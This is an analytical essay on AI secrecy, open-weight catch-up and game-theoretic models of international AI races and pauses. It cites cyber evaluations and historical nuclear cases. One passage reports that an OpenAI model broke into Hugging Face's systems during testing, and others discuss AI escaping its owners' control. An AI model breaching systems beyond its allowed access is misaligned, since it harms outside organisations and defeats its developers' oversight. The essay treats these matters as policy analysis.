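The Manhattan Project is the best historical test of how much time leaks can save a rival. Soviet spies made up less than 0.1 percent of its employees, but they passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material, according to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*. They supplied methods for separating uranium isotopes, plant designs for the Oak Ridge facility, a tiny sample of uranium-235 and part of a bomb's triggering mechanism. Most importantly, two spies gave the Soviets the design of the plutonium implosion bomb, in which explosives compress a plutonium core until a chain reaction begins. Having two sources reassured the Soviets that the design was not American disinformation. Klaus Fuchs, one of the most important spies, had come to the project from the nuclear programme of an ally, Britain.

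The leaked plutonium design also helped the Soviets get around a shortage of high-quality uranium ore, which the Western allies had tried to corner. The Soviets' poorer ore would have made a uranium bomb slower and more expensive to build, but it was good enough for producing plutonium. The leak therefore weakened a control on materials. A rival could weaken export controls on AI chips in the same way by stealing methods for getting more out of the chips it had.

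The Soviet Union tested a copy of the American plutonium bomb on August 29, 1949. The historian David Holloway estimated that it could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without espionage, which implies that spying saved two to three years. The historian Michael Gordin questions whether it saved any time, because Soviet scientists laboriously checked everything they received, though he concedes that the material "surely saved much uncertainty". Checking a design is usually easier than inventing one, so some saving seems likely, but Holloway's figure is a judgment, not a calculation. If Holloway is right, perfect secrecy would have delayed the Soviet bomb by only a few years.

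Delaying a rival by a few years can still matter. In 1948 Stalin refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South because he feared American intervention. He agreed in 1950, partly because he thought the Soviet bomb would deter the Americans. A later Soviet test might have delayed or prevented the Korean War.

The American government also gave some information away. On August 11, 1945, five days after the bombing of Hiroshima, it released the Smyth report, an official account of how the Manhattan Project had worked. Supporters of publication argued that citizens of a democracy should know about nuclear weapons and that the Soviets could easily get most of the information anyway. An official account would also make clear what former employees and journalists could discuss. General Leslie Groves, who directed the project, feared that without the report, uncontrolled leaks would lead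 to a fight in Congress.

Groves thought the real secrets were the advanced technical details, which the Smyth Report deliberately left out. His critics replied that even a general outline would save the Soviets time, and Gordin thinks they were "more right than wrong". The Soviets used the report as a checklist of problems to solve and as a textbook for thousands of engineers. Groves was relying on the omitted details to stay secret, but many had leaked before he published the report, and spies filled some of the gaps.

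### The gap between closed and open-weight models

In AI, a lead lasts months rather than years. The best current evidence on how soon open-weight models catch up with closed ones comes from two organisations. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one index. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests frontier models, published its results on hacking skills in July 2026 in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

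| Measurement | Time | Open-weight models behind by |
|---|---|---|
| Overall, Epoch AI | October 2025 | about 3 months |
| Overall, Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Overall, Raschka | December 2026 | 93 days |
| Cyber, AISI | models of January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| Cyber, AISI | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Cyber, Epoch AI | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

AISI gave the models 70 short tasks and had them attack simulated computer networks. On the short tasks, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which had come out four months earlier. On a 32-step attack that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. It was also cheaper, at about $46 a run compared with $85. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so the results can be used to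 compare the models but not to estimate how often their attacks would succeed in reality.

The cyber figures from AISI and Epoch come from different tests, so the rise between July and October does not prove that the gap is widening. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. A joint test by CAISI and AISI then placed Kimi K3 above GLM-5.2 but still significantly below the newest frontier models, according to Aspen Digital.

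Published gaps understate the leaders' advantage for several reasons. Developers can tune their models to well-known public tests. *How far behind are open models* compared public with private tests and found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The usual figure also measures how long ago the leaders were where the laggards are now, as scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. A government deciding what to hide needs to know how long the laggards will take to reach the present frontier, which will be longer than the usual figure if the leaders' larger computing budgets make them improve faster. Finally, published gaps are measured from public release, so they leave out any period of private use. A laboratory that uses a model privately for three months before releasing it, and sees an open-weight equivalent four months later,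 has had at least a seven-month lead over open-weight models.

Mythos Preview shows that restricting a model can still preserve a lead for some time. In April 2026 Anthropic limited the model to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. By June, Uren (2026) was arguing in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that progress in open-weight models had made the debate about withholding it irrelevant. That was premature. GLM-5.3 came out in August, and if it was six or seven months behind closed models, it had caught up only with those from about January or February, before Mythos. The restriction was therefore still denying outsiders some capability, though probably not for long.

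### Why Chinese developers publish their weights

Since October 2022 the United States has broadly restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, argue that such restrictions make open models more valuable to China. A company that can't count on foreign chips or foreign AI services has good reason to use models it can run and modify itself. The developer of an open model also benefits from other people's work on it. At every model size the researchers examined, the best modified versions repeatedly matched or beat the official releases. Releasing a model openly also lets a developer short of chips win users without running the model for all of them.

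Researchers counted how often developers made their own copies, called forks, of software projects related to language models. Around major US policy events, forks of China-associated projects rose by 0.143 per project per week, compared with 0.012 for US-associated projects. The difference was largest around controls on advanced computing. This is a correlation, and Chinese policy favoured open source before the chip controls. Companies also have commercial reasons to seek many users. The controls probably strengthened China's existing preference for open source.

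Chinese developers limit how long American secrecy can work by releasing open-weight models, because each release gives the capability to criminals, small companies and other governments as well as to China. No American agency can recall the weights afterwards. However, China's progress still depends partly on the United States. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* reports that DeepSeek optimised its V4 model to run on Huawei chips, but that US officials say the company trained it on smuggled American ones. If Chinese developers also rely on distillation, which means training on the outputs of American models, American laboratories could slow the open-weight models somewhat by keeping their best models in-house for longer.

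China could also change its policy on releasing models. In August, Z.ai said it would delay releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). If Chinese developers started keeping such models closed, American secrecy would do more to keep these capabilities from criminals, but no more to keep them from the Chinese government.

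### Whom withholding delays

Even a short delay may be worthwhile if it holds back attackers more than defenders. Commey's model can measure this with the separate rates λ at which sophisticated adversaries and defenders find substitutes. A discount rate ρ makes early access count for more than later access. The model then adds up the benefits *b* and harms *h* of each policy, and subtracts a one-time loss *I* for risks that the developer cannot undo, since nobody can recall published weights. If benefits and harms stay the same from year to year, total welfare is

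*W* = (*b* − *h*)/ρ − *I*

The harms include attacks by sophisticated adversaries and misuse by opportunists, and they fall as defenders gain better tools. The main result is about access. Compared with immediate release, withholding leaves each group with a fraction λ/(λ + ρ) of its discounted access. The baseline rates of 0.95 and 0.70 a year mean average waits of about 1.05 years for the adversaries and 1.43 for the defenders. With ρ at 0.35, the fractions are

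0.95/(0.95 + 0.35) ≈ 0.73 for adversaries

0.70/(0.70 + 0.35) ≈ 0.67 for defenders

Withholding therefore reduces the adversaries' access by 27 percent and the defenders' by 33 percent. Whichever group finds substitutes more slowly loses more. If the adversaries found substitutes at a rate of 0.2 and the defenders at 1.5, the adversaries would lose more. After one year, release would have added 3.7 times as much to the adversaries' expected capability as to the defenders'.

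One weakness is the assumption that attackers and defenders find substitutes independently. A Chinese open-weight release reaches both on the same day, which narrows the difference between them. But not everyone can use it that day, since an intelligence agency can assemble 64 accelerators for Kimi K3 and a small hospital would struggle to. In that case a lack of hardware and staff delays defenders, and releasing the American weights as well would not remove the delay.

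The case for release also depends on much more than access. When Commey tried 2,048 combinations of assumptions, open weights with safeguards gave the best result in 43.6 percent of them. Early access for selected defenders followed by public release was best in 31.3 percent, controlled access in 18.3 percent, and open weights with minimal restrictions in 6.8 percent. These percentages are not probabilities, and they change with the range of assumptions. Controlled access was best in 7.7 percent of cases when he narrowed the ranges and in 32.3 percent when he widened them.

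Suppose a hostile state already has an equivalent model. Withholding the American one no longer affects that state, so the choice depends on how release would affect defenders and opportunists. Say release would help defenders prevent harm worth 0.5 a year, cause opportunistic misuse worth 0.3 a year, and carry a one-time loss of 0.4. The yearly gain is 0.2. With ρ at 0.35, the one-time loss is equivalent to 0.14 a year, so release is better. If the misuse were worth 0.4 a year instead, the gain would fall to 0.1 and withholding would be better, even though it would not affect the hostile state.

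## Is a race safer when rivals know each other's progress?

A state can keep its model weights and methods secret and still let a rival know how capable its models are. If the two states learn that they are far apart, they may compete less and take more care, but if they learn that they are almost level, both may cut corners on safety to get ahead. Which effect is larger depends mainly on how likely a small advantage is to win the race.

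### A race in which caution costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *x*, a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its performance is *x* − *s*, and the team with the highest performance wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster that is equally bad for everyone.

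A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − η if a rival wins safely, where η measures the team's enmity toward its rivals. At η = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at η = 1 it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

The maximum capability μ reflects how much skill and resources matter compared with risk-taking. A team that abandons all precautions gains at most one unit of performance. That is enough to close any gap if μ is 1, but if μ is 3, a weak team may be too far behind to catch up by taking risks.

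Now suppose that there are two states and each knows both capabilities. The leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety *s*. The laggard can overtake it by choosing a safety level just below *s* − Δ, which gives the laggard a payoff of about *s* − Δ. If it accepts defeat, it gets (1 − η)*s*. Overtaking doesn't pay as long as *s* is no more than Δ/η, so the leader chooses

*s* = min(1, Δ/η)

With η at 0.9, a leader that is 0.45 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.5. One that is only 0.09 ahead chooses 0.1, which means a 90 percent chance of disaster.

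If each state knows only its own capability, it can't respond to the gap. A small cut in safety improves its chance of winning but makes a disaster more likely if it does win. These effects balance at

*s* = min(1, *x*/(1 + η))

Strong states are therefore careful, while weak ones take risks. In a third case, states do not know even their own capabilities, and both choose a safety level of min(1, μ/(2η)). Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to this situation in 2013, because the researchers knew their resources but not how hard the problem was.

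With private information, a state with a capability of 1 and η at 0.9 chooses a safety level of 0.53, so there is a 47 percent chance of disaster if it wins. If it learns that its rival's capability is 0, it chooses complete safety and the risk disappears. If it learns that its rival's capability is also 1, both states abandon all precautions and disaster is certain. Disclosure can therefore greatly reduce or greatly increase the risk, and its average effect depends on how often states are close in capability.

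Averaged over all capabilities, the disaster risk with public information is

η/μ − η²/(3μ²)

if μ is at least η. With private information it is (1 + η)²/(3μ²) if μ is at least 1 + η, and 1 − 2μ/(3(1 + η)) if μ is smaller. At μ = 3 and η = 0.9, public information gives 0.30 − 0.03 = 0.27, and private information gives 1.9²/27 ≈ 0.13.

| μ | η | No information | Private information | Public information |
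|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.9 | 0% | 13% | 27% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 44% | 65% | 63% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0% | 8% | 16% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

These percentages are calculated from the model and are useful for comparing the two cases, not for estimating the danger from AI. Under private information, the winner takes big risks only if it is weak, which requires both states to be weak. Under public information, two strong states will also take big risks if they are close in capability. As μ grows, the chance that both states are weak falls with the square of μ, while the chance that they are close falls only in proportion to μ. Secrecy is therefore safer when μ is large. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that information about capabilities could be a hazard, but noted that public information can be safer when μ and enmity are both low.

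Extra competitors usually raise the risk. When μ is 3 and η is 0.9, going from two teams to five raises it from 27 to 51 percent under public information and from 13 to 46 percent under private information. Mergers between teams would therefore reduce the risk in this case.

Lower enmity helps in every case. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) examines one way to lower it, a promise by AI companies to donate part of any enormous profits to good causes. Suppose the winner must give away half the prize, and the companies consider the donation only 20 percent as bad as a disaster. In the paper's formula, this reduces an enmity of 0.9 to 0.5, because the loser has less to lose. At μ = 1 with public information, the disaster risk would fall from 63 to 42 percent. States could try the same thing by promising to share the benefits of AI, if the loser believed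 that the winner would keep the promise.

### When the better performer can lose

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models when states would prefer to pause the development of superintelligence, still treats Armstrong's *Racing to the Precipice* as foundational. But Armstrong's model assumes that the team with the highest performance always wins, however small its advantage. In practice, luck or a wrong choice of approach can also affect who wins.

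Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, therefore add a parameter *m*, which they call decisiveness. As before, each of two states has a capability *x* between 0 and μ, chooses a safety level *s* and has a performance *k* = *x* − *s*. State *i* beats state *j* with probability

*P* = e^(*mk*ᵢ) / (e^(*mk*ᵢ) + e^(*mk*ⱼ))

and its expected payoff is

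*s*ᵢ*P* + (1 − η)*s*ⱼ(1 − *P*)

If *m* is 0, the race is a coin toss. As *m* grows without limit, the better performer becomes certain to win, as in Armstrong's model. Between these extremes, *m* determines how much a given lead in performance raises the chance of winning.

| Lead in performance | Chance of winning, *m* = 1 | *m* = 6 | *m* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 65% | 88% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 95% | over 99.9% |

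A state can gain a lead of 0.1 by accepting an extra 10-percentage-point chance of disaster if it wins. Against an equal rival, this lead raises its chance of winning by 2 percentage points if *m* is 1, but by 38 points if *m* is 20. States therefore have more reason to take risks in more decisive races (those with a higher *m*), which usually makes those races more dangerous.

Two states that know they are exactly level both choose a safety level of min(1, 2/(*m*η)). When η is 0.9, they take every precaution at *m* = 2, but the disaster risk is 26 percent at *m* = 3, 63 percent at *m* = 6 and 89 percent at *m* = 20. A gap between the states lowers the risk, as in these solutions for public information with *m* = 6 and η = 0.9.

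| Gap in capability | Leader's safety | Laggard's safety | Leader's chance of winning | Disaster risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 50% | 63% |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.29 | 72% | 46% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 85% | 10% |

Nearly all the improvement comes from the leader, which can be careful once it sees that it is well ahead. The laggard takes slightly more risk than it would if the states were level, but it seldom wins. So if enmity is high, a leader should not expect a rival to become cautious merely on learning that it is behind.

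Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is less dangerous than private information except when decisiveness is high. In the case they plot, with μ = 1.44 and η = 0.9, public information becomes more dangerous when decisiveness (*m*) reaches 6. This is because states that know they are equally capable respond strongly to changes in decisiveness. When decisiveness falls and luck matters more, they quickly raise their safety levels, because cutting corners no longer improves their chances much. States that can't see each other's capabilities adjust more slowly, and weak ones keep taking risks.

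The value of 6 applies only to that case. In the limit where the better performer always wins, the formulas above give a risk of about 49.5 percent for both kinds of information at μ = 1.44, so the extra danger from disclosure must shrink again as *m* becomes very large. With a larger μ, some extra danger would remain. The paper also states that, in this limit, public information is more dangerous only if μ is above 2.84 (for η = 0.9). This seems to be an algebraic error, since at μ = 2 the risk is already 38 percent with public information and 30 percent with private information.

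In both models, a race is safest when states don't know their own capabilities. This finding is of little use to governments, because they can hardly avoid knowing what their own laboratories can do.

Another extension lets the loser cause a disaster too. The risk then rises, because each state's caution slows only that state but protects both. If the winner and loser contribute equally to overall safety, η is 0.9 and neither state knows its capability, each chooses only 55 percent as much safety as it would if only the winner's safety mattered (unless it would have chosen complete safety anyway). This version may suit AI better than the original, since a laggard's model could break into another organization's systems while still in testing, as an OpenAI model did to Hugging Face in July 2026. Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that a state which minds disasters less makes its rival less careful,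 since the rival must keep up.

### Four historical races

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with four cases from the Cold War, one for each combination of gap and information.

| Case | Gap | Information | Laggard's risk-taking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile gap | Large | Private | High |
| Sputnik | Small | Public | High |
| South Africa's bomb | Small | Private | Low |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Large | Public | Low |

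In October 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles by 1959. The United States believed it was behind and rushed to build its own. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had 4, compared with its own 40.

The rush fits the model, in which a state that thinks it is weak takes risks, but what happened next does not. The United States now knew it was far ahead, yet by 1965 it had more than 1,000 missiles. Some may already have been on order, but the case gives little support to the paper's suggestion that honest Soviet disclosure might have prevented the race. The Manhattan Project raises the same doubt. Albert Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to act, later said that if he had known Germany would fail,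 "I would have done nothing for the bomb." But a large programme can gain supporters and purposes that do not depend on the original rival, and the project kept taking unnecessary risks even after it became clear that Germany would lose.

Sputnik fits better. The United States knew that the Soviet Union had a satellite programme but underestimated its progress, and President Eisenhower gave speed a low priority. After the Soviet launch in October 1957, he made the delayed American project urgent. A launch attempt failed in December, and the first American satellite reached orbit in January 1958. News that a rival was slightly ahead clearly made the United States hurry. Whether the country took dangerous risks is less clear, and a failed satellite launch could not have harmed every state, as the disaster in the model does.

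South Africa pursued nuclear weapons in secret from 1971, assembled its first in 1979 and had six by 1990. The United States was suspicious enough to stop exporting nuclear fuel to it, but no rival started a weapons programme in response, and secrecy may have helped prevent one. However, South Africa was far behind both superpowers, so it's strange to call the gap small. It was also hiding mainly from governments that might have isolated or attacked it, and the model includes neither punishment nor attack.

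Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, most countries without nuclear weapons have not tried to build them, including some with the technical ability, such as Argentina and Brazil. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute this partly to public knowledge of how far ahead the nuclear powers are. They attribute North Korea's decision to build weapons despite the gap to its high enmity. But members of the treaty also get help with civilian nuclear technology, and a country that cheats risks retaliation. These could explain most countries' restraint even if the size of every arsenal were secret.

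The cases show that the model's mechanisms are plausible, but they don't test the model. The researchers chose one case for each cell of the table and mostly observed how hard states competed, which is only indirect evidence about the risk of an accident.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) looks more directly at how people behave when they can see their position in a race. Pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. Each unsafe choice raised a player's chance of a setback after winning or tying, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

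The researchers had expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but found no significant difference. In an exploratory analysis of 338 participants, they found that people were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. People who were behind also tended to take more risks than people who were ahead, which agrees with the calculation above, in which only the leader becomes careful. But the effect of position was statistically significant in one analysis (p = 0.048) and not in another (p = 0.113). Participants faced only a private loss and always knew their positions in the race, so the experiment cannot show whether hiding those positions would have made them play more safely.

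### What the model leaves out

The model's most important omission is the choice to disclose, since it fixes whether states' information is public or private. A real government decides what to reveal after it has learned how strong it is. A state that is far ahead may want to show its lead, while one that is barely ahead may prefer to say nothing. A rival that understands these incentives will draw conclusions from silence. Kocourek, in *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race*, finds that a firm has an incentive to reveal a breakthrough only if its rival has not revealed one and research is costly. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, also treats disclosure as a choice, made by laboratories that discover a hazard.

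Disclosure can also be one-sided. In the model, public information means each state knows both states' capabilities, but Sputnik revealed only the Soviet Union's. If the United States published the abilities of its best unreleased models, China would learn the size of the gap, but the United States might not. The United States, as the leader, would still be unsure how cautious it could be without losing the race, and a large gap is safe because the leader is cautious.

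Rivals' information is also incomplete because AI companies use models internally before they sell them. A rival may know a lot about a company's progress a few months ago but nothing about its progress this month. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models competitors who can observe each other's internal capabilities only after a delay. This assumption is closer to the present situation than complete secrecy or complete openness.

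Emery-Xu's model leaves out theft between states. If a laggard stole the leader's methods, the gap between them would shrink. In the limit where the better performer always wins, with public information and η at 0.9, cutting the gap from 0.9 to 0.45 would lower the leader's safety level from 1 to 0.5. A state that discloses its capabilities but guards its methods badly could therefore lose the benefit of disclosure, especially if the disclosure encourages rivals to steal.

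The two states in the model also have no allies. Allies that pooled their work might gain a safer lead over a rival, or remove competitors from the race, but sharing would give thieves more places to steal from. The states also choose only once, so they cannot reward restraint, punish cheating or agree to stop. Doing so would require them to know something about each other's progress, so disclosure may have a value that the model cannot measure.

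### How decisive is the race in AI?

To apply the model, a government needs to know *m*, but there is no obvious way to measure it. It would have to observe many races with different leads and count how often the leader won, and frontier AI is a single continuing contest with no agreed finish line. Arbel and Tokson (2026) go further in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, arguing that the competition between the United States and China is not a race at all. If there is no single prize, a state can be ahead for years without winning anything, and the model is of little use.

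Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest judging decisiveness by how predictable the research is. A technology that improves on an existing one is likely to be more decisive than one that depends on finding a new idea. Their example of a race that became more decisive over time is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the uncertainty had fallen enough for the Americans to forecast how long a bomb would take. Spending then rose quickly, reaching 0.4 percent of American GDP by 1944. The project went ahead with its first test even though the physicist Edward Teller had feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

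AI has features of both stages. Developers can improve models fairly predictably with more computing power, which suggests high decisiveness. But open-weight developers have usually caught up with new closed models within months. Small leads have so far not decided the race, which favours openness about capabilities.

That could change if AI systems take over most AI research. A laboratory with slightly better models could use them to improve its next models faster, and a lead of weeks might grow until nobody could catch up. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, simulates this with two competing economies. The leader's initial advantage in technology, its use and computing hardware lasts between 3 and 24 months. The simulation then follows the gap between the economies for 20 years.

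The gap eventually closes in about 20 percent of the simulations, almost regardless of the length of the head start. But where investment adjusts quickly, the leader's income reaches 100 times the follower's in 46 percent of simulations with a 3-month head start and 62 percent with a 24-month one. In 96 percent of all these extreme outcomes, better AI directly speeds up further improvements in AI. A government trying to judge whether a lead will be decisive should therefore look for signs of this feedback as well as measure the present lead.

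The percentages are weak evidence of what will happen. The parameter for self-reinforcing progress was equally likely to take any value from −0.3 to 0.5, and any value above zero produces runaway growth, so more than 60 percent of the simulations had runaway growth built in. Sytsma chose wide ranges because several important quantities have no precedent. The report also assumes that AI works reliably and stays under control, so it cannot show how much safety a state might sacrifice to stay ahead.

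Better data would help, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that there is still little data on how far AI has automated AI research. The review adds that rapid progress could happen inside laboratories before it much affects the economy, and that outsiders might not see it until the developer decided to release something. A rival government may therefore learn later than the leader that the race has become decisive.

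Ding cites OpenAI's own account of starting a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. This looks like the Sputnik effect, set off by rumours alone. It shows that a close competitor can redirect its work quickly, but it doesn't show that the competitor neglects safety when it does.

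If decisiveness is low now and likely to rise, a leader could be open about its capabilities today and become more secretive later. But rivals would notice the change. If a state published its test results for years and then suddenly stopped, rivals would have reason to think the decisive stage had begun, and they might start cutting corners without knowing how large the gap was.

States' beliefs about how decisive the race is also matter, even when they are wrong. Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that both states know the true value of *m*, but note that a state may cut corners merely because it thinks its rival expects a decisive race. A government that tells its public that whoever leads in AI will rule the world may therefore make the race more dangerous, even if it publishes everything its models can do.

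## When can rival states trust each other to slow down?

Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, two assumptions behind calls for an American race to superintelligence: that the first state to build it will gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care about survival above everything else. They argue that these assumptions make the race too dangerous to enter. If they are right, each state would hold back as long as it believed the other was doing so, and an agreement to slow down would need no enforcer.

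### Why winning might be worse than not racing

A military advantage from AI is decisive only if the system improves too fast for rivals to catch up and can stop a nuclear power from retaliating. A rival that sees such a system coming has a reason to attack before the system is ready. Rapid improvement also gives researchers little time to work out how to control the system. If a system that could defeat any foreign army escaped control, it would be just as dangerous to its owner. Even an obedient system would give the few people in charge of it enormous power over their own country, making a coup far more likely to succeed.

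Katzke and Futerman doubt that secrecy would help. A rival can watch data centre construction, energy use, supply chains and researchers' activities. It keeps pace if its spies can steal the research, and has more reason to attack if they can't.

A state that accepts this argument is in a trust dilemma, so inspections can miss some violations as long as each state stays confident enough in the other to show restraint. When a race is very dangerous, little confidence is needed. Katzke and Futerman think two governments could build much of this confidence by showing each other that they are rational. That would be difficult, since each would have to know how the other judges the danger.

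In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that even very advanced AI is unlikely to make a nuclear power safe to attack. He reasons that nobody could test such an attack realistically, and that the defender could use decoys or disconnect its systems from outside networks. If Fearon is right, a state has less to gain from winning the race and less to fear from losing it. But Karl Mueller points out in the same volume that stability depends on what leaders believe the technology can do, even if they are wrong.

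### Leaders who would rather race

A leading state that expects to win, keep control of its AI and stay ahead permanently is not in a trust dilemma, because it may prefer racing over joint restraint however much it trusts its rival. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher, mostly supports Katzke and Futerman, but its model shows when this objection to their view holds.

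Suppose a state values a safe victory at 1, a safe defeat at −1, a disaster at −9 and joint restraint at 0. Let *p* be the chance that the winner loses control of its AI. If the state races alone, it can expect

(1 − *p*) − 9*p* = 1 − 10*p*

This is less than 0, the value of joint restraint, once *p* is above 10 percent. Now suppose that both states race and the leader has a 90 percent chance of finishing first. It can expect

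(1 − *p*)(0.9 − 0.1) − 9*p* = 0.8 − 9.8*p*

If the leader thinks *p* is below about 8 percent, it prefers a mutual race to a mutual pause. Game theorists call this Deadlock. Better inspections can't solve it, because the leader doesn't want the agreement. Between 8 and 10 percent, the leader would like a mutual pause but would cheat on it, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

According to the post, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Elon Musk have both put the risk of disaster at 10 percent or more. Governments may judge the risk differently. A government that thinks disaster is only twice as bad as victory is good would not prefer joint restraint unless it put the risk above one third.

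Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, treat both games as special cases of one model. Their subject is AI that can replace human thought in most or all economic and military tasks. The first country to build it gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If either country hurries, both suffer an expected harm *c*. A careful country has a chance *x* of beating a hurried one. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

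(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

With *A* at 10, *B* at 2 and *x* at 0.2, the left side is 2.4. If the shared harm exceeds 2.4, both countries can keep to a careful pace, although each will still hurry if it expects the other to.

A repeated version of the game adds the returns that countries earn from ordinary AI while they wait. Suppose *c* is 1, so a prisoner's dilemma remains, and each country sticks to its chosen pace. If the new AI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each period, restraint holds only if careful development earns at least 0.16 more per period than hurrying. If the chance is 50 percent, careful development must earn at least 1.4 more. An agreement is therefore easier to sustain while both countries think the new AI is far off. The threat of retaliation can also help, but only if each country can detect cheating. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General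 Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also finds that growing shared risks, such as misuse and proliferation, could make cooperation possible.

### When pausing is each state's best choice

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* examines when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve each state's own interests. Two states each choose whether to race or pause. A state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of causing a disaster, a figure based on surveys of experts. The result depends on four variables:

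- The capability gap between the two states.
- The winner's advantage, *W*. A safe victory is worth 1 and a safe defeat 1 − *W*, so at *W* = 1 the loser gets nothing.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, *C*. A disaster is worth −*C* to both states, and *C* can be greater than 1.
- Technological uncertainty, σ. In the formulas this is the inverse of decisiveness, so a larger σ makes a small lead less likely to win.

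For two states that are exactly level, the formulas give these results:

| Conditions | Both race if *C* is below | Both pause if *C* is above |
|---|---|---|
| *W* = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| *W* = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| *W* = 1, σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

Between the two values, the states are in a trust dilemma, where both pausing and both racing are stable outcomes. Above the higher value, each state pauses even if its rival races, so neither needs to trust the other. A smaller prize and a less decisive race both make this easier to reach.

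When one state has a clear lead, the two may make different choices. Suppose *W* is 1, σ is 0.1, and the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both states made the same choice. Both race if *C* is below 1.4, and both pause if it is above 3.6. In between, the leader pauses, but the laggard races because the leader's caution gives it a chance to overtake. In that range, the leader needs to persuade the laggard that disaster would be worse than defeat, rather than assure it that the leader will hold back.

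The word "moratorium" is slightly misleading, because in the model's formulas a state that pauses can still be the first to build superintelligence, and it does so safely. The model therefore fits a delay for safety work better than a permanent ban, under which no state would build superintelligence.

The paper argues that fear of uncontrolled AI is rising, and cites open letters, American opinion polls, the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park and the new government safety institutes. This evidence shows growing concern, but it doesn't show that any government thinks a disaster would be several times as bad as victory would be good. The states in the model also choose only once, so neither can respond when it sees the other stop or cheat.

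### How quickly news of a stop must travel

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed, but said that enforcing one would be very hard. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies whether competitors could stop without an enforceable agreement.

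In the simplest version of the model, two firms develop a technology at the same speed, and a firm that stops can never restart. Each firm's profits grow at rate α as its own technology advances and shrink at rate β as its rival's does. While either firm is still developing, a disaster can permanently end both firms' profits. The rate at which disaster strikes is the hazard, λ. At a constant hazard of 0.1 a year, the average wait for a disaster is ten years. Once both firms have stopped, the danger is over and they keep the profits from what they have built.

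If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends once the hazard has risen to α. Beyond that point, a firm racing alone would lose more from the added danger than it would gain in profit, so it would stop too. Its rival can predict this and safely stop first.

Perfect transparency prevents an endless race, but the firms still go further than they would if they decided together, because each ignores the damage its progress does to the other's profits. Together they would stop when the hazard reached α − β. Suppose α is 0.5, β is 0.25, and the hazard starts at 0.1 and grows continuously at 40 percent a year. Deciding together, the firms would stop after 2.3 years, with a 31 percent chance of disaster by then. Acting separately, they stop after 4 years, with a 63 percent chance.

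Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm learns of its rival's stop after a random delay. If one firm stops first, its rival pulls ahead during the delay, and the danger continues. If the delay is long, a firm may gain nothing by stopping first, and both can keep racing until disaster, though stopping together is also a possible equilibrium. If the delay is short enough, both firms stop in every equilibrium. Each would still prefer to stop second, but waiting brings little advantage when the other will soon react.

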